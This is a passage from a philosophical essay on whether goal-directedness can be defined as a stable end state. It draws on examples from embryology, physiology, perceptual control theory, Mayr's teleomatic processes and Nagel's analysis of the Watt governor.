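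All the individuals eventually reach their goals if the choices are random enough. With ten equally likely states and a fixed goal, the chance that an individual has not reached it after fifty steps is 0.9^50, or about half of one per cent. Butterfield admits that this should not be called control or feedback, because nothing guides the individuals towards their goals. He says that one could add rules that reduce the distance to the goal at each step.

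A system can stay in a state that is not stable in the sense the definition of goals requires. If we reverse the sign of *k* in the temperature equation, a body at exactly 37 °C with no heat load stays there forever, like the balanced pencil, but a body at 37.1 °C keeps getting hotter. A dead individual also stays dead, more reliably than a living thing stays in any state. Butterfield does not have to call death a goal, because he specifies the goal state in advance in his model and does not infer it from the fact that the individual stays there.

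Requiring a system to stay in its end state "for ever" is also too strict for biology. If we replace "for ever" with "for as long as nothing too unusual happens", we get something like Heylighen's approximate attractors. Butterfield's treatment of states is more useful as it stands. The goal in his model is a macro-state, a class of detailed states that we group together for some purpose. A body can therefore remain in the macro-state of being at 37 °C while every molecule in it moves. Defining goals as macro-states also allows for end states that involve considerable visible change.

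### Values and paths

Even in homeostasis, the maintenance of some variable near a steady value, the end state is a range. Principia Cybernetica Web gives the range for human body temperature as about 35 to 40 °C, which is what a person can tolerate and is wider than the normal range for a healthy body. Within the normal range, temperature rises and falls by about half a degree or more each day, with its lowest point in the early morning, so body temperature can be stable without staying at a single value.

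In development, the value is supposed to change. The biologist C. H. Waddington coined the word "homeorhesis", from the Greek for "similar flow", for the tendency of a developing system to return to a path. For example, a child who stops growing during a serious illness often grows unusually fast afterwards and catches up to the height they would have reached by then without the illness. Homeostasis would instead keep the child at the height they had before the illness.

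The same equation describes this if *x*∗ changes with time and *x* is the *difference* between the child's height and the path. The path is stable if the difference shrinks after a disturbance. *The Non-linear Dynamics of Meaning-Processing in Social Systems* (2009) describes this using Waddington's landscapes, in which a low point extended through time becomes a valley. A system that follows the valley may move from side to side without leaving it.

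When a system follows a path to a final stage, the whole path might be stable, or only the final stage. If the path is stable, a disturbed embryo would soon return to the normal sequence of stages. If only the final form is stable, the embryo might reach it through stages that no normal embryo goes through. Two experiments more than a century apart help to distinguish these possibilities.

In 1891 the German embryologist Hans Driesch took sea urchin embryos that had divided into two cells and shook them in sea water until some of the pairs separated. He expected each cell to produce half a larva. Three years earlier Wilhelm Roux had killed one of the two cells of a frog embryo with a hot needle, and the other had developed into half an embryo. Driesch's isolated cells at first divided as if each were still half of a whole, and each formed an open half-sphere instead of a closed ball. The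 half-spheres then closed up, and some became complete swimming larvae. He later obtained complete larvae from single cells of four-cell embryos.

The larvae had the normal form but were smaller than normal, so the cells had not made up for the missing material. Not every part of the embryo could form a complete larva, either. The upper four cells of an eight-cell embryo generally develop into a hollow, ciliated ball without a gut. In attractor terms, each cell of the two-cell embryo is in the basin of the complete larva, while the upper half of the eight-cell embryo is outside it.

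Driesch eventually concluded that no machine could behave like this, since half a machine does not turn itself into a smaller whole one, and he appealed to a non-material factor called entelechy. As with Russell's similar claim about alternative means, the conclusion does not follow, because the cells of an embryo affect one another and removing one changes what the others do. Roux's result supports this explanation. He had left the dead cell attached to the living one, and when later experimenters removed one cell of a two-cell frog embryo altogether, the other could form a whole embryo.

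Vandenberg, Adams and Levin (2012), in *Normalized Shape and Location of Perturbed Craniofacial Structures in the Xenopus Tadpole*, disturbed the development of a later and more complicated structure, the face of the African clawed frog. They interfered with a pump that moves hydrogen ions across cell membranes, and the embryos grew into tadpoles with misshapen and misplaced facial organs. They followed these tadpoles as they grew, marked reference points on images of their heads, and statistically compared their shapes with those of normal tadpoles.

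Over the first few months, the jaws and the branchial arches (which support the gills) approached their normal shapes and positions. This happened before metamorphosis, when a tadpole rebuilds much of its body anyway. The misplaced organs moved forwards, backwards and sideways in ways that the organs of normal tadpoles do not, which suggests that the tadpoles were restoring the normal arrangement of the face rather than the usual path to it. Undisturbed tadpoles also become more alike in the shape of their facial cartilage as metamorphosis approaches.

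But only some of the defects corrected themselves, and the cause of a defect seems to matter. In a later experiment with only one or two replicates, tadpoles deformed by the drug thioridazine remodelled both their cartilage and their eyes, but tadpoles exposed to ivermectin showed no significant remodelling. Vandenberg and colleagues suggested that facial organs measure their position relative to their neighbours. However, according to *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles*, the earlier research left unclear how the animals detect a defect or what starts the remodelling. The experiments therefore give good evidence of an attractor for the form of the jaws and arches, but much less evidence about the mechanism that produces it.

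### Recovering some features but not others

Driesch's larvae regained their form but not their size. Lenia, a computer simulation, lets us examine this kind of partial recovery more closely. It consists of a grid of cells whose values change according to the values around them. Under some rules, it produces compact patterns that keep their shape as they travel across the grid. Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026) studied four of these patterns in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*. They blocked out regions of the grid so that nothing there could influence nearby cells, and started each pattern in 360 directions in each of ten layouts.

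A travelling pattern never returns to exactly the same state, so the experimenters counted a disturbed pattern as recovered if its shape returned to its normal range of variation. They measured that range from 5,400 snapshots of each undisturbed pattern. Three of the four patterns often turned away from the blocked regions and survived, although the rules include no instruction to avoid them. The fourth usually broke up.

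The experimenters then placed a small blocked patch at each point of each pattern. When a pattern recovered, it regained its shape but often travelled in a new direction. Cool and colleagues call this partial equifinality. They attribute it to the attractor being a continuous family of states, which all have the same shape but differ in position and direction. The rules favour no particular direction, so nothing restores the old one. Large changes of direction occurred only when the recovery was long and the shape became badly distorted on the way, which suggests that the pattern had come close to the edge of its basin.

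If the end state of such a pattern is its shape, the pattern can change direction and still recover. But if the end state is its original heading, the pattern often fails to reach it. So when we call an end state stable, we have to say in what respects the system returns to it, and "the normal larva" or "the normal face" doesn't specify those respects without further description.

### Cycles

A beating heart never settles into one state, so no moment of its cycle is a lasting end state. The rhythm as a whole can still be an attractor. An early beat that starts in the upper chambers usually resets the heart's natural pacemaker. The beats that follow come at the ordinary interval, but at different times than they would have otherwise. Similarly, the Lenia patterns recover their shape but not their direction.

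A cycle is an attractor only if the system returns to it from nearby states outside it, so regular repetition alone does not make a cycle stable. A frictionless pendulum swings forever, but if a push widens its swing, the swing stays wider. Center Leo Apostel describes a more complicated case in its simulated reaction networks, where disturbances can turn one organization into another and eventually back. A group of organizations connected in this way can be more resilient than any of its members.

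So "state" in the definition has to mean a pattern that may include change. It then covers a range of temperatures, a path of growth or a heartbeat, but probably not everything cyberneticists have called a goal. Principia Cybernetica Web also allows a goal to be a gradient, which ranks states as better or worse, so that control becomes a continual search for improvement. If there is always a better state to move to, the process has a direction but no end state, so the definition does not apply to it.

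### Goals that end the process

A cheetah that has caught a gazelle stops chasing it. Stopping once the goal is reached is one of the marks of goal-directed activity on Russell's list, but it is hard to reconcile with a definition that requires a stable end state and its maintenance. The cheetah does not maintain the state of having just caught a gazelle. It eats what it can, leaves the rest and is hungry again within a few days.

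Stability must mean more than the permanence of past events if it is to distinguish goals from other outcomes. Once the cheetah has caught the gazelle, nothing can change the fact that it did. But the same is true if the cheetah trips over a root during the chase, and tripping is not its goal.

The better reply is that a cheetah that lost its catch while still hungry would resume hunting. If the gazelle struggled free, the cheetah would chase it again, and if a hyena stole the carcass, the cheetah would soon look for another gazelle. By contrast, a cheetah that trips over a root doesn't try to trip again after getting up. During the chase, the cheetah also responds to each of the gazelle's turns by closing the distance between them. The attractor is a distance of zero, and the cheetah has to keep moving to reach it because the gazelle moves. On this view, the catch is a stable end state for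 as long as the cheetah is hunting, even if that is only half a minute.

In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama describe such goals as "transient attractors" in the continuous interplay of an animal's perception and movement, and they connect these goals, as means and ends, to the animal's maintenance of itself. The cheetah's hunger would create the attractor and its meal would remove it. The chase has then reached its end state, and the attractor's disappearance does not show that the end state was unstable.

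Pacific salmon return to their home stream to spawn and die soon afterward, so their end state doesn't last long. But if a flood carries a salmon back downstream before it has spawned, the fish will swim up again. If "maintenance" means that a system would restore its end state after losing it too soon, then salmon maintain theirs, and the definition still covers one of its standard examples.

This reply does not cover every case. A worker honeybee can follow an intruder that dodges and runs, so its attack has both plasticity and persistence. But when it stings a mammal, it usually leaves its sting in the skin and dies, so it cannot restore the result afterwards. A defender of the definition can say that the end state is the safety of the nest, which the other bees go on protecting. The stable end state then belongs to the colony, and the single bee's attack is only one way the colony maintains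 it. Otherwise the defender has to accept that some goals are end states that a process reliably reaches but does not maintain.

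## Why is the end state the goal, and which of the states reached is it?

Calling an end state a goal could look like a play on words, because the "end" of a journey can mean either where it stops or why it is made. A bus that breaks down on the motorway has reached its end only in the first sense.

Wallace, in *The Modeling of Nature*, distinguishes three meanings of "end". The first is a terminus, the point where a process stops, as when a falling body hits an obstacle. The second is a perfection or good, as when a seedling grows into a plant that has everything a member of its species should have. The third is an intention, as when a builder has a house in mind before gathering the materials. The definition of a goal as a stable end state starts from the first meaning and adds neither a good nor an intention, so it needs another way to explain why a breakdown isn't the goal of a bus journey.

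### The argument from varying means

The psychologist William James compared Romeo with iron filings near a magnet. Nahas (2025) retells the comparison in *Organisms as Agents*. If a card blocks the filings, they stay pressed against it indefinitely, whereas Romeo finds a way around whatever blocks his path to Juliet if he can.

This contrast suggests an argument for identifying the goal with the end state. Suppose that a process reaches the same end state by different means in different circumstances, and that the means it uses in each case would not work in the others. We can explain each means separately, by saying that Romeo climbed because there was a wall and waited because there was a guard. But to explain why the means fit the circumstances in every case, we have to mention the end state. Since we expect a goal to explain why one thing happens rather than another in given circumstances,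 and the end state does this, the end state is the goal.

The bus's breakdown plays no such part. The driver didn't choose turns based on whether they would lead to a breakdown, and if the engine had lasted longer, the bus would have kept going.

This argument relies on the explanatory role of end states, so it depends on how well they explain behaviour. It also doesn't tell us *which* end state is the goal. When Romeo reaches Juliet, he usually also reaches her family's house, so a neighbour might think he was drawn to the house. If Juliet went to Friar Laurence's cell one day and Romeo went there too, the neighbour would learn that the house was not his goal.

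### Walsh on goals and means

Walsh's *Mechanism and purpose* generalizes the explanatory part of this argument. Walsh holds that every scientific explanation needs an invariance relation and an elucidating description. An invariance relation is a reliable pattern in which changing one thing would change another. An elucidating description is an account of how the two are connected.

In a mechanical explanation of shivering, the invariance relation holds between the mechanism and its effect. The explanation describes how signals from cold skin reach the brain and how nerves then make the muscles contract. In a teleological explanation, the relation holds between the goal and the means. If the goal were different, the means would be different too, other things being equal. This explanation describes how shivering contributes to the goal by releasing heat that warms a cold body.

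Fever is a good test of the idea. During an infection, the body's set point may rise from 37 °C to 39 °C. A person whose temperature is 38 °C then shivers and asks for another blanket. When the set point falls back to 37 °C, the same person at 38 °C sweats and throws the blankets off. The temperature is the same in both cases, but the goal has changed, and so have the means of reaching it.

Changing a goal requires changing something physical. Aspirin, for example, lowers a fever by blocking the production of prostaglandin E2, which acts on the hypothalamus during a fever. But if a cold bath keeps a feverish person from ever reaching 39 °C, the shivering doesn't stop. The means therefore depends on which end state the body is now organised to reach, whether or not it gets there. Walsh's invariance relation has to be understood in this way, or the shivering would depend on a future event.

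According to Nahas, Walsh explains how a means conduces to a goal using what Aristotle called hypothetical necessity. An axe, for example, has to be hard if it is to cut. This seems too strong for processes with plasticity, because when several means would do, the goal doesn't require any particular one. Someone who is too hot can sweat or move into the shade. The goal of staying near 37 °C explains why they do something to cool down, but not why they sweat when moving would have worked as well. Explaining that requires knowing more about the person and the mechanisms involved.

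### If the mechanism explains everything

If physiologists could trace every nerve signal and muscle contraction that leads to a bout of shivering, the goal would seem to add nothing to the explanation. Behind this objection is a general principle defended by the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, explanatory exclusion, according to which an event can't have two complete and independent explanations.

Walsh agrees that the mechanical explanation is complete, but claims that the teleological one is too. Each is autonomous, and replacing either with the other would lose some of the explanation. Walsh therefore concludes that Kim's principle is false.

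The earlier example of Ann's kidneys shows what might be lost. They produced 1.6 litres of urine on a mild day and 0.6 litres on a hot one. A mechanical account of each day would describe her hormone levels and the flow of fluid through her kidneys, but it wouldn't need to mention that each amount was what she needed to stay in balance.

A critic can reply that a good mechanical account covers more than single days. We could use a general model of the kidneys to calculate how much urine they produce for any amount of sweating, and work out from this that Ann stays in balance. But we would have to look for that pattern in the model's results, and the pattern isn't peculiar to kidneys. A locust regulates its water with different organs, so we can learn nothing about it from a model of Ann's kidneys. The explanation that an animal loses less water in one way because it is losing more in another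 applies to both Ann and the locust.

Nahas reports that Fulda compares goals to viscosity. Molecules make a fluid viscous, but physicists characterise viscosity by relating it to other large-scale properties, such as density, not by describing the molecules. Similarly, we can use goals in explanations without defining them by the mechanisms that produce goal-directed behaviour.

Walsh's reply defends teleological explanation convincingly, but it is less convincing as a refutation of Kim. Kim's principle concerns explanations that are independent of each other. Nahas, who is sympathetic to Walsh, allows that causal relationships in some sense make teleological explanations true. Kim could say that two explanations related in this way aren't independent, so his principle doesn't exclude either of them. The definition of goals requires only that neither explanation exclude the other.

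Biologists also explain things by their end states without mentioning goals. The statistician and biologist R. A. Fisher did this to explain why many species produce about equal numbers of males and females. Suppose that 20 males and 80 females have 100 offspring together. The males average 5 each and the females 1.25, so parents who produce sons can expect more grandchildren. The proportion of males then tends to rise until it reaches one half, where the advantage disappears. The philosopher Elliott Sober pointed out that this explanation works whatever the original proportion was and however it changed. An end state can legitimately explain something without being a goal, since hardly anyone would say that equal numbers are the population's goal. Nahas recognises that the resemblance between such explanations and teleological ones threatens Walsh's claim that teleological explanation is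 a distinct kind.

### Separating the plankton's end states

The argument so far assumes that we know which end state a process is directed at. Okasha thinks this is a serious weakness of the system-property view, because a system's actual behaviour falls far short of determining its goal. He allows that considering hypothetical behaviour might help, but would rather look for something inside the organism.

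Wright's plankton example shows why actual behaviour isn't enough to identify a goal. The plankton's daily movement in a lake may keep their light and oxygen steady while protecting them from predators. An experimenter can change one of these conditions in a tank and leave the others alone.

| Change in the tank | If the plankton defend a light level | If they defend an oxygen level | If they keep away from fish |
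|---|---|---|---|
| A brighter lamp | They swim down | They stay | They stay |
| Less oxygen at their depth | They stay | They move to find more | They stay |
| A fish at their depth | They stay | They stay | They move away |

Wright relied on experiments of the first kind, with lamps. They support his claim that the goal concerns light, but the animals' behavior is more complicated than he described. Water fleas, which are common freshwater plankton, swim deeper in daylight if the water contains chemicals released by fish, even when an experimenter has added the chemicals and no fish are present. So the light level they settle at depends on the smell of predators, and they avoid predators only as well as light and smell allow.

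Even the claim about light needs a further test, because some biologists think water fleas respond mainly to how quickly the light changes, not to how bright it is. An experimenter could dim the lamp very slowly. If the animals defend a level of brightness, they should gradually rise, but if they respond to the speed of the change, they may stay where they are.

### The test for the controlled variable

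Perceptual control theory, which the control engineer William Powers developed, has a general procedure for such cases. The theory treats behaviour as a way of controlling what an organism perceives. Powers (2011), in *Perceptual Control Theory*, describes a control loop with two independent variables. One is the reference signal, which specifies the value that the system should perceive, and the other is the disturbance. The procedure is called the test for the controlled variable, and goes roughly as follows:

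1. Guess which variable the system is controlling.
2. Work out how much a disturbance would change that variable if nothing opposed it, and then apply the disturbance.
3. Measure the actual change. If it is as large as predicted, reject the guess.
4. If the change is much smaller, find out what opposed the disturbance and check that it was something the system did.
5. Prevent the system from sensing the variable. If the guess is right, control should fail.
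6. Think of other variables that would also have stayed steady, and look for disturbances that affect them differently.

A little algebra shows what to expect in the third step. Let *r* be the reference value, *d* the disturbance and *p* the value that the system perceives. If the system's output is *K* times its error, and this output adds to the disturbance, then *p* = *K*(*r* − *p*) + *d*. Solving for *p* gives

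*p* = (*Kr* + *d*) / (1 + *K*)

A disturbance *d* therefore changes *p* by only *d*/(1 + *K*) once the loop has settled. If *K* is 19, a disturbance that would otherwise change *p* by 20 units changes it by 1.

An experimenter who looks only for things that change may overlook the variable that matters most. For example, blood glucose may not change much after a meal because the body is controlling it. *The Psychologist* describes a sugary meal as a disturbance to blood glucose, not as a stimulus that causes a response. Marken's *Doing Research on Purpose* criticises the usual methods of the behavioural sciences and recommends perceptual control theory instead.

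A demonstration with two rubber bands shows why the last step is needed. The demonstrator knots the bands together and holds one end, while a volunteer holds the other and tries to keep the knot over a dot. If the bands are equally stiff, the volunteer has to move 5 cm to the right whenever the demonstrator moves 5 cm to the left. An onlooker might conclude that the volunteer's goal is to mirror the demonstrator's hand. But if the demonstrator's band is twice as stiff as the volunteer's, the volunteer has to move 10 cm to keep the knot over the dot, while someone who was only mirroring would still move 5 cm.

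There are always more variables to consider. The volunteer may be watching the knot's shadow, for example, which we could test by moving the light. Okasha is right that watching a system in ordinary conditions often leaves several candidates, but experiments can eliminate many of them without opening the system up. Some candidates are also just different descriptions of the same thing. We don't need an experiment to decide whether Ann is keeping the litres or the kilograms of water in her body constant.

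### When the value reached is not the set point

A body with a set point of 37 °C can settle at 39 °C under a constant heat load without having 39 °C as its goal. If we double the load, the body settles at 41 °C, and if we remove it, the body returns to 37 °C.

A runner and a feverish person can both have a temperature of 39 °C, but only the feverish person has a set point of 39 °C. If we cool both by half a degree, the runner sweats less but doesn't start to shiver, while the feverish person shivers or at least tries to keep warm. We can therefore identify their different goals by how they respond to the disturbance, even though they started at the same temperature.

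So we can't always find a goal by reading off the value at which a system settles. A defender of the definition could say that the runner's goal is a range around 37 °C, which the body stays within under various heat loads. Alternatively, the defender could identify the goal with the set point. This is more exact, but the goal may then be a state that the system never reaches while the load lasts.

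### Ends within ends

*Doing Research on Purpose*, a New Books Network interview with Marken, mentions research on how baseball players catch fly balls as a use of the test. If we ignore air resistance and the player's eye height, a ball seen from where it will land appears to climb steadily, meaning the tangent of its angle above the ground grows by the same amount each second.

To see why, let *u* be the ball's horizontal speed, *T* its total time in the air and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. After *t* seconds its height is ½*gt*(*T* − *t*), and its horizontal distance from the landing place is *u*(*T* − *t*). For a player standing at the landing place, the tangent of the ball's angle of elevation is the height divided by the distance, or *gt*/(2*u*), which grows at a constant rate. The tangent grows at an increasing rate if the player is too close to the batter, and at a decreasing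 rate if the player is too far away. So a player who runs backwards in the first case and forwards in the second can reach the ball without predicting where it will land.

Researchers disagree about what players keep steady, but on this account it is the ball's apparent climb. Most of us would say that the player's goal is to catch the ball, and the player might say that it is to get the batter out. If the ball hits the ground, the player stops caring about its apparent climb and throws the ball to a base. This suggests a way to find out how ends are nested. A system pursues one end as a means to another if it gives up the first when it no longer serves the second, or changes the first end's target to serve the second.

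Kidney action, water balance and survival are nested in a similar way, but the test gives a more complicated result here than it did for Ann's water budget. Suppose she eats an extra 9 grams of salt. Her blood becomes more concentrated, she gets thirsty and her kidneys keep more water. A litre of fluid as salty as blood contains about 9 grams of salt, so she ends up with roughly an extra litre of water until she gets rid of the salt. Her body would not do this if it were regulating only the amount of water in it. It lets the amount of water rise above normal for a while to keep the concentration near normal.

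If she loses a lot of blood, the volume and pressure of her blood, without which she would die within hours, take priority over its concentration. Her body then releases vasopressin and keeps water even if her blood is already too dilute. So neither variable always takes priority, and the shift between them makes sense if both serve her survival.

Survival isn't always an organism's highest goal, though. Pacific salmon stop eating when they return to fresh water, and use up their bodies to reach the spawning grounds. In *Function and Teleology*, Garson reports that the philosopher Christopher Boorse counts both survival and reproduction as an organism's "apical goals".

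According to Nahas, one theory of organisms as self-maintaining systems implies that continued existence is the only possible goal. Nahas objects that people whistle, which doesn't help them survive, and smoke, which makes them less likely to survive. One could extend the theory to habits that maintain themselves, but that would imply that people wave to a waiter in order to be able to wave again.

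Nahas suggests instead that an organism's many goals fit together in a way of life. Squirrels bury acorns, lick their wounds and hide from dogs, and these activities are all part of living as a squirrel, not just of staying alive. This account describes squirrels well, but it would be hard to disturb a squirrel's way of life in an experiment and measure how much of it the squirrel restored.

A state is a goal only in relation to a process, so the definition doesn't require a single top-level goal. The apparent climb of the ball can be the goal of the player's running, while getting the batter out is the goal of the whole play. Garson similarly says that a system can have several goals, and that we can analyse a complex system as a hierarchy of goal-directed systems. He rejects the criticism that someone has to stipulate these goals arbitrarily. For the water content of blood, he says that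 the definition of a goal and a basic understanding of physiology are enough to identify the goal as about 90 per cent. He is right that the answer isn't arbitrary, but the salt example shows that a basic understanding can pick out the wrong variable.

### Represented, selected or good

Some philosophers would choose among the plankton's end states without asking which one the plankton defend. One proposal is that the goal is the state represented by something inside the organism. Okasha describes a system that compares its actual state with an inner representation of its goal and then changes the actual state. If plankton work like this, we could look for the representation, but we would still have to decide what it represents. A nerve signal that rises with brightness and makes the animal swim down, for example, might represent bright light or danger. Garson points out that most accounts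 of biological information rely on function, and on the standard theory functions depend on natural selection. The proposal may therefore have to appeal to selection to identify the goal.

Selection can also directly determine which state is the goal. The evolutionary biologist George Williams held that calling something a means to a goal implies that selection shaped it for that goal. On this view, if the benefit is safety from predators, as Okasha suspects, the plankton's goal would be to avoid predators, and their response to the lamps would show only which cue they use.

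A goat born without working forelimbs is a harder case for this proposal. Nahas describes how it learned to move on its hind legs, and how its bones, muscles and tendons changed to suit. Selection had not shaped goats to walk on two legs, yet that goal explains why this goat's spine and pelvis changed as they did. A defender could say that selection favoured getting about, and that the goat did so in an unusual way, but this broader goal doesn't explain those particular changes.

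A third proposal is that the goal is whichever end state is good for the organism, and Bedau makes value part of the definition itself. This proposal also favours safety from predators over constant light. However, the plankton still reliably swim deeper in a tank that smells of fish but contains none, where doing so brings no safety and may take them away from food. Benefits can also be accidental. Garson discusses a doctor who saves a patient's life after hearing an unusual heartbeat. The heart did nothing to make sure that anyone heard the sound.

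Part of this proposal's appeal comes from Wallace's idea of an end as a completion. A seedling in poor soil may stop growing at a few centimetres tall, and it seems wrong to call that height its goal. We can explain why without saying that a taller plant is better. The seedling starts growing again if we move it to good soil, whereas a mature plant given more soil doesn't go on growing indefinitely.

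The two ideas give different answers when a body defends a state that is bad for it. Someone with obesity who loses weight usually becomes hungrier and uses less energy than their new size would predict, so they tend to regain the weight even if losing it has improved their health. Nobody following Wallace would call the higher weight a completion, but anyone who accepts the definition has to count it as a goal of the body's weight regulation, at least while the body keeps defending it.

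## Does the definition exclude a marble settling in a bowl?

A marble released in a bowl settles at the bottom, a dropped stone lands on the ground, and night always ends in daylight. These outcomes are more regular than most biological outcomes, but few people would call any of them a goal. The definition has to exclude at least some of them if "stable end state" is to mean more than "what usually happens in the end".

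The definition easily excludes daybreak. Mayr (1992), in *The Idea of Teleology*, complains that philosophers have used *telos* both for the goal of a process and for the point where it merely stops, which would make day "the telos of the night". Daylight is not a stable end state, because it gives way to night again, and nothing in the night is conducive to it. Although day has followed night for billions of years, nothing corrects a delay in the dawn. The tides gradually slow the Earth's rotation, which lengthens the day by about two milliseconds a century, and nothing speeds it up again.

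### Running down and coming back

A falling stone is more like a goal-directed process. It reaches the ground whether it falls from a roof or a cliff, and whether someone drops or throws it, so it has some plasticity. But if it lands on a ledge halfway down, it stays there without compensating for the obstacle, so it has no persistence.

Rivers are harder to classify. Mayr thinks it would be misleading to describe a river's flow into the ocean as teleological, but a river gets past obstacles better than a stone does. If a landslide blocks the valley, the water rises behind it until it flows over the top or around by a lower route. Compensating for the blockage in this way looks very much like persistence.

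A gas is also a borderline case. Suppose the air in a sealed, insulated box is warmer at one end than at the other. Heat passes from the warm air to the cool until the temperature is the same throughout, wherever the warm air was at the start. If someone then warms one corner, the temperature evens out again at a slightly higher value, so the air returns to a uniform temperature but not to any particular one. An insulating partition across the middle would stop the process, and the air would not compensate for it.

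A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom from any side, even if someone pushes it on the way, unless the push sends it over the rim. A damped pendulum, which friction or air resistance gradually brings to rest, behaves the same way when gusts of wind disturb it.

| Process | Usual end | Plasticity | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night passing | Daylight | No | No |
| A stone falling | Lying on the ground | Yes | No |
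| Air in a box evening out | The same temperature throughout | Yes | After local warming, but not against a partition |
| A marble in a bowl | Resting at the bottom | Yes | Yes, up to the rim |
| A damped pendulum swinging | Hanging still | Yes | Yes |

The air and the marble differ less than they appear to, because the marble is also running down. Friction uses up its energy until none is left. Whether we describe such a process as running down or as coming back depends largely on whether something disturbs it after it has settled.

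Bedau calls the search for a condition that excludes cases like the marble the equilibrium problem. Nagel had conceded that plasticity and persistence apply to "well nigh all processes in which some equilibrium state is restored". He thought that if all these processes had goals, the term "goal-directed" would no longer distinguish anything and could be dropped. Bedau includes frictionless pendulums among the troublesome cases, but this seems to be a mistake, since they don't return to their old swing after a push. The problem still arises for damped pendulums and marbles.

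The definition could exclude the marble by requiring more persistence, so that a process must find a way around obstacles to count as goal-directed, but this would also exclude thermostats. If someone stands a card in the bowl between the marble and the bottom, the marble rests against the card indefinitely, like the iron filings in William James's comparison with Romeo. Likewise, a thermostat doesn't find another way to warm the room when someone unplugs the heater.

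### Processes that end by physical law alone

Mayr calls processes like those of the stone, the river and the gas "teleomatic", meaning that they reach their ends automatically, through natural laws acting on the properties of the material. Some teleomatic processes stop when they have used up their potential, as when a hot piece of iron cools to room temperature. Others stop because something gets in the way, as when a falling object hits the ground. Mayr also counts radioactive decay as teleomatic, since every lump of uranium decays according to the same laws. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had earlier suggested the word "finious" for processes that tend towards a final state, because he found "teleological" too strong for them.

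According to Mayr, teleomatic processes may have endpoints but never goals. It makes no sense, for example, to ask for what purpose lightning struck a particular tree. He contrasts teleomatic processes with teleonomic ones, which are goal-directed because of a program, meaning a set of coded or prearranged instructions that exists before the process begins. He thought an animal's DNA contains such instructions.

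Nagel objected that Mayr could not apply this distinction consistently. As Okasha reports the objection, if a process is not goal-directed because it is automatic, then neither are the workings of a clock, which Mayr wanted to include. A wound clock fits Mayr's description of cooling iron, because its spring unwinds and its wheels turn according to the laws of mechanics until the spring's energy runs out.

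Mayr could reply that the arrangement of the wheels is a kind of program. He at first extended the term "teleonomic" to human artefacts, even to loaded dice, because someone has fixed them to give a wanted result. But that makes it hard to say why the shape of a bowl is not a program for bringing marbles to the bottom. By 1992 he regarded artefacts as mere analogues of teleonomic systems. This makes the clock less awkward for him, but it doesn't solve the problem, because he also says that every step in carrying out a biological program strictly obeys natural laws, just as a clock does. The word "alone" in "by physical law alone" can therefore only mean "without a program", so what the definition excludes depends on what counts as a program.

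The philosopher Eve-Marie Engels made this point using the example of a stone. If we can predict that a stone will fall when someone lets go of it, she argued, we can say that it is programmed to fall, and Mayr's distinction disappears. Mayr replied that if a stone in the mountains falls and kills someone, Engels would have to say that it was programmed to kill. This doesn't follow, because a program can lead to results that it doesn't encode, as when a salmon's migration takes it past a hungry bear.

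Mayr's better argument is that natural laws produce very general end states, while programs produce specific ones. All stones fall downwards, but each salmon returns to its own stream. However, a marble also returns to the bottom of its own bowl, so specificity doesn't exclude it. More importantly, the definition of a goal as a stable end state doesn't mention programs. Its defenders can call the cases they want to exclude "teleomatic", but they need a different reason for excluding them.

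### A marble in thick oil

If someone fills the bowl with very thick oil, the marble no longer rolls past the bottom and back. It creeps down the side and stops. Let *x* be its distance from the bottom, measured along the bowl, and let *R* be the radius of the bowl's curve. Close to the bottom, the slope under the marble is about *x*/*R*, so the pull back towards the bottom is *wx*/*R*, where *w* is the marble's weight less the upward push of the oil. The oil resists with a force of *c* times the marble's speed. In thick oil the marble moves so slowly that its inertia hardly matters, and the two forces almost exactly cancel:

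*c* dx/dt = −(*w*/*R*)*x*

If we write *k* for *w*/(*cR*), this becomes

dx/dt = −*kx*

which is the equation for a body returning to 37 °C with no heat load, with distance from the bottom in place of distance from the set point. Suppose that *k* is 0.5 per minute. A marble that starts 2 cm from the bottom is then about 0.7 cm away after two minutes and 0.3 cm away after four. These are the same numbers as for a body that starts two degrees too warm, except that they are in centimetres and minutes instead of degrees and hours.

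The marble and the body also respond alike to a steady disturbance. If a slow current in the oil would carry the marble along a level surface at 1 cm a minute, the marble settles 2 cm to one side of the bottom, where the slope pulls it back as hard as the current pushes it. A body under a steady heat load likewise settles two degrees above its set point. A body with integral control obeys a different pair of equations and would return to exactly 37 °C, but the definition doesn't require integral control, and many of the usual examples of goal-directedness lack it.

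We can't tell the marble from a simple temperature regulator by how the marble's position and the regulator's temperature change over time, because both systems have the same kind of attractor, each with a basin. Anyone who thinks only the regulator has a goal must find the difference in something the equations for these changes leave out, such as how the system's parts produce the correction.

### Nagel's condition and the Watt governor

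Nagel looked for the difference in the relations between the variables. Besides plasticity and persistence, he required the variables that govern a goal-directed system to be independent, or "orthogonal". Within certain limits, any value of one variable must be compatible with any value of the others at the same moment.

His main example was the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines. Two heavy balls hang on hinged arms from a spindle, which the engine turns. If the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards, and a linkage partly closes the valve that lets in steam. The engine then slows down, the balls sink and the valve opens again. This keeps the engine's speed near a set point while its load changes, though, like a body under a heat load, the engine settles slightly away from that point. A heavier load needs more steam, so the valve has to stay wider open, which it does only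 if the balls hang lower and the engine runs slightly slower.

Nagel points out that once someone disconnects the governor, the spread of its arms no longer depends on the engine's speed. Someone could spin the governor by hand while the engine stood still. Arm spread and engine speed depend on each other only because an engineer has connected them, not because of a law of nature. According to Tugby, the marble is supposed to be different because the laws of motion fix both the force that displaces it and the force that restores it, so the two forces can't take just any combination of values.

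Whether two variables are independent could depend on how much physics we know. In *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*, Suppes reports that Nagel defined independence relative to the *known* laws of nature and was content with that. Nagel had pointed out in 1961 that people once regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed because they believed each kind of matter moved to its natural place. Better physics led them to reclassify both. Nagel left open whether the present distinction between systems with and without goals always has an objective basis.

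A defender of the definition should probably prefer the actual laws to the known ones. Otherwise a steam engine could lose its goal because of a laboratory discovery, even though the engine had not changed. This amendment makes it clear what independence is, but it is much less clear which variables have to be independent. Bedau considers six ways of filling this gap or replacing the condition, and argues that all six fail.

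### Rubber, balloon and magnetic pendulums

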